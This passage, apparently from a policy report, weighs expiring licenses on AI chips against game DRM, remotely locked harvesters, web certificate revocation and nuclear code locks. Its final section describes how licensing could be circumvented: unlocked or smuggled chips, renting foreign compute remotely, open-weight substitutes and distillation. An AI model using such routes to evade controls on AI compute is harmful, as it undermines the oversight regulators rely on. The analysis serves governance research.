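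These failures also give honest users a motive to break the lock. Techdirt pointed to evidence that *Resident Evil Requiem* runs better with Denuvo bypassed, which might tempt paying customers to bypass it. If a regulator's renewals often failed, hospitals and laboratories that had no wish to misuse anything could likewise want bypasses. Dangerous users could then use the bypasses that harmless users had paid for.

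### The farm machines from Melitopol

Manufacturers can put similar locks on physical goods. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

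The report relied on an unnamed contact in Melitopol for most of these details, but Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the equipment, also said the machines were remotely locked, according to the German broadcaster DW. It is less clear who locked them. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credited the dealer, Agrotek, while The Drive (2022) noted that the reports did not identify anyone.

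CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to get past the locks, and DW reported that some experts thought this could be done. None of these reports establishes whether the consultants succeeded or how long the locks held. The thieves could also sell the machines for parts. The locks at least delayed use of the machines and made the theft less profitable.

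This was revocation, which works only if the harvester can be contacted. Expiry would also have stopped a harvester that the thieves kept out of contact, but it might have stopped the harvester of a Ukrainian farmer who lost the mobile network during the harvest.

### Most copying or the most determined user

A game publisher can tolerate a good deal of piracy. Its lock works if it leads enough people to pay during the first three months, even though a skilled cracker could play for free from the start. A regulator may have to stop that cracker too, because locking 99% of unauthorized users out of a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack would be poor protection if the remaining 1% included the people who intended to do it. Volckmann's estimate is an average over many buyers, so it doesn't show how well a lock would hold against one well-funded group.

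Games are unusually hard to protect, partly because once someone has cracked a game, everyone else can download the result. Readable model weights would spread just as easily, and a bypass for licensing firmware might too, but a physical attack that has to be repeated on every chip would not. Denuvo also has to protect games on ordinary computers that their owners fully control, whereas designers of chip licenses can build the hardware to resist tampering by its owner.

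Those trying to unlock AI chips could be much more capable than those who crack software. Hobbyists defeated Denuvo, a copy-protection system for video games, but a state could employ laboratories full of engineers and would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

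## What does the revocation of website certificates show?

When a browser opens a secure website, it receives a certificate, a signed file that links the site's domain name to a public key. The browser uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, which is private only if the key belongs to the site. Without a certificate, someone on the same wireless network could pose as the user's bank. Every certificate has an end date, so website owners have long had to renew a permission that browsers check automatically.

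Organizations called certificate authorities issue the certificates. Some are companies, such as DigiCert and GoDaddy, while Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit. Before issuing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a random value there. Browsers come with "root" certificates for the authorities they trust. An authority normally uses its root key to sign an intermediate certificate, then uses that certificate's key to sign the websites' certificates. The browser follows these signatures back to one of its root certificates.

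Sometimes an authority has to revoke a certificate before it expires. A thief who copies a site's private key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate. A domain may change hands while the former owner still holds a valid certificate, or the authority may discover that it did not check an applicant properly.

### How browsers learn about a revocation

In the oldest method, each authority publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, and browsers download it. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and that one of Apple's had grown to 76 megabytes. Downloading a list that large before showing a page would keep the user waiting.

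With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority about a single certificate. The reply is usually smaller than a kilobyte, but the browser still has to wait for it, and the authority learns which site the user is visiting.

Websites can avoid both problems through "stapling". The site regularly obtains a signed, dated proof of its certificate's status and sends it to visitors with the certificate. But each site's administrator has to turn stapling on, and in 2015 only about 3% of certificates were on servers that consistently supported it. An impostor with a stolen key could also leave out the proof. To prevent that, a site could request a certificate with a "must staple" instruction, which told browsers to require a current proof. This amounted to a permission that the site had to renew every few days. Very few of Let's Encrypt's users requested the instruction,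 according to its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*.

Browsers also need a rule for when they cannot reach the authority. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the addresses for downloading revocation lists were available. If browsers had refused to open a page whenever they could not complete a check, they would have blocked many honest sites, and users would probably have blamed the browser. Most browsers therefore opened the page anyway, which is called failing open. But an attacker who can intercept a user's connection can often block the check too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

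### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues examined how well website owners, certificate authorities and browsers handled revocation in practice. They used 74 scans of the internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, and found about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. For six months they downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day. They also ran 244 test cases, with different kinds of certificates and failures, on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

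By the end of the study, certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates. Most of these revocations followed the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose private keys. Even before Heartbleed, more than 1% had been revoked. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found only about 13% of the owners who should have asked for a revocation had done so a month after Heartbleed was announced.

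On default settings, no browser both made all the necessary checks and rejected certificates whose status it could not determine. Internet Explorer did best. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation, and those on Android accepted a certificate even when the website supplied proof that the authority had revoked it.

Chrome relied partly on a list of revocations, limited to 250 kilobytes, that Google sent to browsers in advance. The list contained about 41,000 of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues found, or less than 0.4%. Google selected revocations partly by their stated reasons, so some of the omissions may have been harmless. But the list also left out 351 of the 392 revoked certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites.

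These results are more than a decade old, and browsers have improved. Firefox, for example, can now download a compressed record of revocations through a system called CRLite.

### The move to shorter lifetimes

A browser can recognize an expired certificate without being sent a message, by comparing the end date with the computer's clock. Browser makers have therefore pressed for shorter lifetimes. According to *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days* (Ristić, 2025), certificate authorities resisted in 2020, but Apple forced them to accept a limit of 398 days. Apple's devices would reject certificates with longer lifetimes, which authorities would then have struggled to sell.

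In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates to 47 days by 2029. Apple proposed the change. Twenty-five authorities voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. All four browser makers that voted supported it. The forum also shortened how long an authority can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain.

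| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate's contents are correct when the authority issues it but become less reliable with time. Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to replace a cryptographic algorithm if someone finds a weakness in it. The ballot describes revocation services as unreliable because they protect nobody until several parties have acted, and calls validity periods "incredibly reliable".

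Shorter certificate lifetimes help when a browser misses a revocation, because a stolen key then works only until the certificate expires. If a thief is equally likely to steal the key at any point in the certificate's life, it remains useful for half that life on average, which is 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

TWCA, one of the authorities that abstained, agreed that shorter lifetimes could improve security but thought 47 days too drastic. According to Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA warned that some websites that could not automate their renewals might abandon encryption. The rule would then have made visitors to those sites less safe.

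Let's Encrypt had already tried to balance these concerns when it began issuing 90-day certificates in 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates available to everyone. Under the same assumption about thefts, a stolen key would be useful for an average of 80 hours. These certificates are optional, and *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) says there was no plan to make them the default, because many users had not fully automated their renewals.

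As lifetimes shortened, live status queries became less important. The forum voted in August 2023 to stop requiring authorities to answer them, according to zhullyb's *How's Mozilla CRLite going now* (2025). Let's Encrypt turned off its service on August 6, 2025. At its busiest that year, it had handled about 340 billion queries a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gave privacy as the main reason for closing it, followed by the work of keeping it running. Google's certificate authority delayed its withdrawal until May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

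In early December 2026, the industry limit on certificate lifetimes was 200 days, and most Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announced that the default would fall to 64 days on February 10, 2027. A maximum of 45 days is to follow by February 2028. Certificate authorities continue to publish revocation lists because even a short-lived certificate can do harm before it expires.

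### When a certificate expires by mistake

A website owner who renews certificates early can wait out a failure at the certificate authority. When Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on May 8, 2026, existing ones kept working, according to mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026). Most automatic systems renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days, which leaves 30 days to retry if renewal fails. A six-day certificate leaves much less time for repairs.

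Renewing early does not help if nobody knows that a certificate is about to expire. At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson supplied to mobile networks to manage the connections of moving phones. The software's failure affected all 25 million direct customers of the British operator O2, and service took almost 23 hours to return fully. SoftBank in Japan also lost service, and Tech Monitor (2018) reported that an estimated 11 countries were affected.

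Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the British regulator's investigation report, explains that Ericsson had written the certificate directly into the software. Nobody had told O2 that this might cause a failure, and O2's tests were not designed to find it. Engineers took around 12 hours to find a fix that worked, then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. A data center operator could be equally careful and still lose the use of its chips because of an expiry date it did not know was in a supplier's code.

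Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, knew that one of its certificates was about to expire. Firefox accepts add-ons, small programs that add features such as ad blocking, only if Mozilla has signed them. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on that intermediate certificate. It expired early on May 4, 2019, and add-ons stopped working for millions of people. Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, so some people lost them immediately and others much later.

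Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla's teams had made different assumptions about what Firefox checked. The team that signed add-ons believed that Firefox ignored certificate dates. The browser team knew that Firefox ignored the dates on each add-on's own certificate, but may not have realized that it still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested what would happen when the intermediate certificate expired.

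Mozilla first made Firefox fail open by sending an update that stopped browsers from rechecking add-ons. This protected users whose browsers had not yet run their daily check. Mozilla then needed a new intermediate certificate, but the root key needed to sign it was in secure offline storage, and an engineer had to drive there. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), the company began distributing the repair in less than nine hours, and most users received it within another six to 12 hours. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

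Mozilla recovered fairly quickly because it had a separate way to send updates to most browsers. An authority that licensed isolated AI chips might have no such connection. Keeping its signing key offline would make the key harder to steal, but could also make it slower to use in an emergency.

### DigiCert's mass revocation

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found a mistake in one of its methods for checking domains. It had failed to put an underscore in front of some of the random values that customers published to prove they controlled their domains. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, it had to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours.

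DigiCert notified its customers on July 29. Alegeus, which runs benefits portals for the health care industry, sued in Utah the next day and asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant after hearing only one side. Alegeus argued that customers would lose access to their health care accounts, that the mistake was DigiCert's, and that a week's delay would do little harm. The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert sent its notices.

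The order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert had also heard from other customers and browser makers about the risk to critical infrastructure. Less than an hour after the order, the company extended the deadline for all affected certificates to August 3. Rowley (2024) reports in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, that many customers then claimed exceptional circumstances. Staff could not review the claims in time, so they let nearly everyone wait until the new deadline.

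The main obstacle was that most customers still replaced certificates by hand. Some mistook the warning email for a scam, and others never saw it. heise online's *DigiCert* reported that one large German telecommunications company ordered extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates. Even some customers with automated systems could not meet the 24-hour deadline.

DigiCert finished revoking the website certificates on August 3. Three days later, Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* counted 26,373 of the affected certificates still in use, down from 33,201 on July 30. The certificates' owners may not have noticed a problem if visitors' browsers did not check for revocation.

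The case alarmed the industry. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for a CA/Browser Forum meeting in Tokyo, called such court orders "an existential threat". The slides noted that the forum's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation, and that the court had not received all the contract documents. The contract plainly allowed revocation, but it did not prevent the delay because Alegeus could reach a judge before DigiCert could present its argument.

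Let's Encrypt had retreated from a mass revocation before DigiCert did. In 2020 it announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of an error in its checks, but it revoked only 1.7 million. The rest were due to expire within three months, because its certificates lasted 90 days.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI authority that relied on revocation could expect similar pleas from hospitals, banks and other customers with urgent reasons for delay. Expiry would put more of the burden on customers, who would need a new permission to continue and could not gain time just by blocking the authority. But customers could still ask a court to order a renewal, and officials could still grant one under pressure.

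Website certificates also show that frequent renewal is practical when computers can do the work. Let's Encrypt's servers check whether the applicant still controls the domain, which takes seconds. They do not check whether the website is honest, so a fraudster who controls a domain can keep renewing its certificate. For an AI model, the authority might need to know whether researchers had found a dangerous new capability or whether a customer was misusing the model, and automatic renewal would not reveal either.

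A 47-day permission that a computer always renews gets no more human review than a permanent one. An authority could combine automatic renewal with a list of customers or models to refuse, but people would still have to find the danger and decide to add a name to the list.

The greater difficulty is that browsers enforce certificates to protect their users. A website owner with an expired certificate cannot change the clocks on visitors' computers, and most visitors want the check to work. Some users click past the warning, but they mainly put themselves at risk. A chip license, by contrast, restricts the chip's owner, who may want the check to fail. The reliability of certificate dates is therefore weak evidence that an expiry date on a chip license would restrain that owner.

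The comparison is closer when someone other than the user runs the hardware. A cloud company could refuse to run a model that lacks current permission, and the customer would have no physical access to the equipment that made the check. But the company would lose revenue by refusing, so someone would have to make sure it enforced the rule.

Browser makers supply much of that discipline on the web. The forum's rules bind a certificate authority only when software makers adopt and enforce them, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (version of December 3, 2026). About a month before DigiCert's mass revocation, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from another authority, Entrust. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failings had involved late revocations. Google could threaten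 an authority's whole business without waiting for a court or a new law. A government that relied on cloud companies to check AI permissions would need a comparable penalty for companies that accepted expired permissions.

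## What do the coded locks on nuclear weapons show?

The coded locks on nuclear weapons restrain the people who hold the device, as chip licenses would and a browser's certificate check does not. The United States has used these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), since the early 1960s. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a particular code. A thief or mutinous officer who had the weapon but not the code should not be able to use it.

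A nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorizes its use and never detonate otherwise. Peter Feaver (2017), a political scientist at Duke University, explained why these aims conflict in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate. If an enemy believes a surprise attack could leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike first. But a single unauthorized explosion could start a nuclear war. Letting junior commanders fire on their own authority makes the weapons more certain to work but misuse more likely. A lock has the opposite effects. Feaver said that no balance between the two aims is permanently right.

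### American weapons on allied bases

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies, whose own aircraft and missiles would carry them in a war. American soldiers kept formal custody, but a visiting inspection team found their control inadequate and possibly illegal, according to an online history of the coded locks (PALs) by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University. In Germany and Turkey the team saw armed aircraft ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist with the team, told the sentry to shoot the bomb.

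Allied governments might also lose control of their own forces. According to an account Bellovin quotes, the French government set off a nuclear device in Algeria during a generals' revolt against President de Gaulle, to keep it out of the military's hands. Rogue American officers were also a concern, though a lesser one. Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, and a general who served under him later said he had worried that Power was unstable.

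The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change, according to a July 1961 memo by John Pender, a State Department official, which is described in the National Security Archive's notes on the declassified records. Pender was troubled by the impression that field units would use their weapons without waiting for the president. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, had proposed mechanical and electronic locks. Pender replied that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, but would probably remove the main motive for doing so. The locks on the harvesters from Melitopol similarly reduced the value of stealing them.

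President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deliveries of nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

### Kennedy's order

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buying locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the advice he received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

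1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorized use by troops. Protecting a captured weapon would take further development. He left the legal requirements out of the review.

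Kennedy chose the broadest of five options for the locks. He could have locked only the allies' most dangerous weapons, but his choice also covered weapons held by American forces, including those based in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft in European waters. The plan had an estimated cost of about $23 million and a completion date of August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work among the government's most urgent projects.

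Wiesner also answered officers who feared that the locks would make the weapons less ready for war. Commanders could keep the code at any level, and in an emergency they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, making it as ready as it had been without a lock. This flexibility made the order easier to accept, but it also meant that installing the locks did not settle how tightly the president would control the weapons.

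### Fourteen years to finish

The armed services resisted PALs for a long time. Bellovin explains that they eventually accepted the locks because they gained more freedom in a crisis. They could spread weapons over more places, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still control their use. Petrie hoped for a similar bargain over AI chips and export controls.

Some nuclear weapons had coded locks by the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

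In 1974 an armed dispute broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. The US defense secretary found that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Installing the PALs took two more years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older mechanical locks, according to Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), as cited by Bellovin.

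The Navy kept PALs off its weapons at sea. A submarine's weapons faced little risk of capture, no foreign troops held them, and a message with the code might not reach the submarine. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required most of a submarine's crew to take part in a launch. Much later it added a separate control to its missile submarines.

The government owned all these weapons and gave the project its highest priority, yet it took about fourteen years after Kennedy's order to finish. Updating the firmware on AI chips might be much faster than sending technicians to bombs, but only if the chips' private owners installed the update.

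### The row of zeros

NSAM 160 did not cover Minuteman, a long-range missile the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States. In August 1963, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to add locks, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he claimed that SAC installed the locks but set the code to eight zeros, because it worried more about a lock delaying a launch than about an unauthorized launch. Crews followed a checklist that included making sure nobody had dialed in any other number. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he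 was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

When the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about the story, the military replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.

Blair (2015) answered the military's denial with the Air Force's own documents. A Minuteman manual from 1973 gave eight zeros as the normal setting, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The 1978 manual had such a step. SAC's official history for 1977 describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers and send it to the crews with a launch order. This shows that the crews had previously had the code beside them, which is hard to reconcile with the denial, at least for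 the 1970s. For the 1960s, Blair relied mainly on the fact that the earlier manuals contained no unlock code.

SAC made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, and planned to let one of the two officers in each control center sleep during a shift. With one officer asleep, SAC could no longer rely on the two to watch each other, so it needed a technical barrier.

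The story does not show that the PALs in Europe were also set to zeros. Blair's 2004 essay calls the Minuteman locks PALs, and the Defense Department's definition is broad enough to include them, since it covers launching as well as arming. But the department's handbook lists PALs separately from the codes that missile and bomber crews need. Bellovin gives the example of B-1 bombers on alert. Their bombs' PALs were unlocked before takeoff, but the crews still needed another code to use the bombs.

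The zeros illustrate what Feaver called the "paradox of control". Tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which senior commanders may never learn about. Feaver said that past reviews had found faults in rules and human behavior more often than in equipment. An AI regulator's staff could similarly defeat its scheme by issuing a year's chip licenses in advance because they were tired of complaints about interruptions.

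### How Britain managed without codes

Britain long relied on other safeguards for its own weapons. The BBC program *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs needed only a simple key, not a code from higher command, until the last of them left service in 1998. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended American-style locks in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that the locks would imply its officers might disobey orders.

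British missile submarines relied on trusted officers and on procedures that required several crew members. Each also carried sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroyed the government. A lock that only London could open might have left the submarines unable to fire after such an attack, which was the situation Britain had built them for. The British approach depends on choosing and supervising everyone with access, which a company selling AI chips worldwide cannot do.

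### A permission with no end date

Like chip licenses, PALs fail closed, since a weapon that receives no code stays locked. But a PAL does not make permission expire. In peacetime nobody has permission to use the weapon, so there is nothing to renew. Once someone has entered the code, no deadline forces them to ask again. Commanders could revoke permission, however. Bellovin quotes Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that the code system allowed them to recall control during and after a crisis.

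The military does change its codes. In April 2024 Air Force Global Strike Command reported that one base had moved its "annual nuclear code change" from a manual process to a remote one. Changing a code limits the harm from a leak because the old code stops working. But a missile is just as usable afterward, and nobody has to decide whether to keep it in service for another year.

Locking an AI chip would also disrupt everyday work far more than locking a nuclear weapon does. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades and still deter an attack, so a missing code might do no harm until a war. But an AI chip is useful only while it runs, and a missing license would stop paid work immediately. A chip authority would therefore face constant pressure to approve renewals, even though a single mistaken refusal would usually do much less harm than a weapon failing in wartime.

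A closer parallel to expiry is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. War on the Rocks published an article by an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that makes US warheads, which explains that every active American warhead contains tritium. It decays with a half-life of about 12.3 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is

2<sup>−*t*/12.3</sup>

About 5.5% of the tritium decays in the first year. Roughly 75% remains after five years and 57% after ten. Technicians at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina refill the containers that hold the gas and ship them back to the military. Miller and Harvey (2017), in *The looming crisis for US tritium production*, wrote that without fresh tritium every few years, American warheads "become duds". The Lyncean Group, a science discussion group, cites a more cautious 1999 Energy Department finding that no US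 weapon could function as designed without tritium.

Tritium decay has some of the properties that designers of chip licenses want. The holder of a warhead cannot stop the decay by turning back a clock or blocking a message, and needs a supplier to replace the lost tritium. But nobody chose tritium to control weapons, and it would do so poorly, because a stolen weapon might remain dangerous for years and a country that could make its own tritium would not need the original supplier.

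Tritium's decay is also a risk for a weapon's legitimate owner, who has to keep replacing it. Miller and Harvey warned in 2017 that the United States would soon be unable to make enough tritium for its own arsenal. A chip authority could similarly become unable to reauthorize legitimate users' chips if it lost its signing keys or its budget.

### Bombs, chips and files

The conditions that help a lock work on a nuclear weapon are mostly missing from commercial AI.

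| | US nuclear weapons | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, all on a government inventory | Millions, with no complete register | As many copies as people make |
| Custody | The state | Mostly private companies, in many countries | The developer, its customers or anyone who downloads them |
| Lock | Part of the weapon's design or fitted by the government | A proposal, not yet a product | Encryption, which protects the file only until someone obtains a readable copy |
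| Guards | Soldiers and specially screened staff | The owner's own security | The security of whoever holds a copy |
| Copying | Requires scarce materials and specialized factories | Requires an advanced chip factory | Takes a computer and storage |

Government laboratories design American nuclear weapons and their locks together, although the first PALs had to be added to existing weapons. Chipmakers could also design a lock into a chip from the start, but their customers might prefer chips without one.

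The lock is also only one of several protections on a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department's handbook requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each goes through a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, followed by periodic checks. If intruders get past the guards, security forces must recover the weapon immediately, so the lock mainly has to hold until those forces arrive. A data center's guards would be working for its owner, so if the owner were trying to defeat a chip license, the license might have to hold for years.

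A stolen bomb can be recovered because its absence is noticeable and it exists in only one place. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and seizing one copy leaves any others in circulation. The nuclear comparison therefore supports locks on chips more than locks on weights. It is most useful for a small number of chips in a guarded data center, where a government could count the machines and control physical access to them.

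Even then, the risks would be divided differently. The US government would be harmed if its nuclear weapons failed when needed or if someone misused them, so it has reason to take both dangers seriously. A chip owner would lose money whenever a license arrived late, while the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. Owners would therefore tend to ask for longer licenses and easier exceptions, and regulators might hear far more from them than from the public.

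Foreign buyers would also have reason to object, because they might fear a hidden "kill switch". The United States offered other nuclear powers information about PALs to help them control their own weapons. It approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but Soviet officials weren't interested. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistan had later worried that American technology in its warheads might contain a secret kill switch. China's internet regulator raised the same suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

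## How could expiring permission be circumvented?

Someone whose AI chip stops for lack of a license may only need to find another chip or another model, whereas a group that steals a nuclear weapon it can't unlock has no easy substitute. Designers of chip licenses openly discuss this problem and three others: an owner might defeat the lock, obtain or save up licenses dishonestly, or steal the key that signs them. They propose remedies for each, but most have not yet been built.

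### Using other chips

Chips made before licensing began would keep working unless their owners installed a lock, but their share of the world's computing power would fall quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that rate continued and every new chip had a lock, the old chips would supply about 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

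A small share of chips can still be enough to train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 56 days. Meta had used about eight times as many for its largest Llama 3 model. Newer training methods also make it easier to combine chips in different places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

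The unlocked stock includes chips that reached China despite US export controls, and estimates of their number differ widely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a brief news summary, cites the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an earlier judgment that diversion was relatively small. Licensing would make newly smuggled chips less useful, because they would soon need renewals, but it would not affect chips already running without a lock.

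A company can also rent advanced chips in another country without importing them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

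The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses in its chip rules, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS counts linked data centers together. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to these companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

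The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by December 5, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also thought Chinese developers might respond by training models at home and running them overseas.

Chip licensing would have the same problem, because a license identifies a chip and perhaps its owner, but the person using the chip may be renting it from abroad. The usual remedy is to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such checks as straightforward for a single provider but much harder to coordinate among several, since one provider may not know which customers another has turned away.

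An American licensing scheme would not cover chips that China makes for itself. Experts cited in the same survey disagree about how good these chips are. Some say Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key equipment, while another finds that China's newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The survey also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip industry. A mandatory lock could have a similar effect if foreign buyers saw it as a reason to avoid American chips.

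Substitutes have time to emerge because on-chip controls would take years to deploy. The survey repeats a CNAS estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If work began today, the controls would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and late 2034, when the United States and its allies might no longer dominate advanced chipmaking.

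### Using other models

A user who loses access to one model may be able to use another instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* placed the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and one of the analyses in the hardware survey found Chinese models competitive within months of leading American releases. But a rival model may match a particular dangerous ability much sooner or later than it matches overall performance, so the average lag can mislead. In the Fable 5 dispute, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already identify the flaws in Amazon's report.

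Distillation can shorten the lag and weaken rules that apply only to large training runs. A developer could train a large model under license and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it, which makes adaptation hard for regulators to track.

The published remedies are to revise thresholds continually and, eventually, to test models' capabilities as well as counting computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work showing that models well below current thresholds can pose serious risks, but that a threshold low enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

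Substitutes put a limit on how long a refusal to renew is useful. Suppose a comparable open-weight model appears *L* months after the release of a restricted one. If officials discover the danger *d* months after release, and the holder's current permission then lasts another *e* months, the refusal denies the holder that ability for about

*L* − *d* − *e* months.

If a substitute arrives after eight months (*L*) and officials find the danger after two, just after the holder has renewed for three, refusing the next renewal blocks the capability for three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can switch it off at once and block the capability for six. If officials take five months to find the danger, the three-month permission expires just as the substitute arrives, and the refusal achieves almost nothing. Finding dangers early therefore matters as much as having a good lock.

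In some cases this calculation understates the effect of expiry, because an open-weight model may need more chips than the user has or lack the tools and support that made the original useful. It can also overstate the effect if the user has kept what they needed from the original model, such as a list of software flaws.

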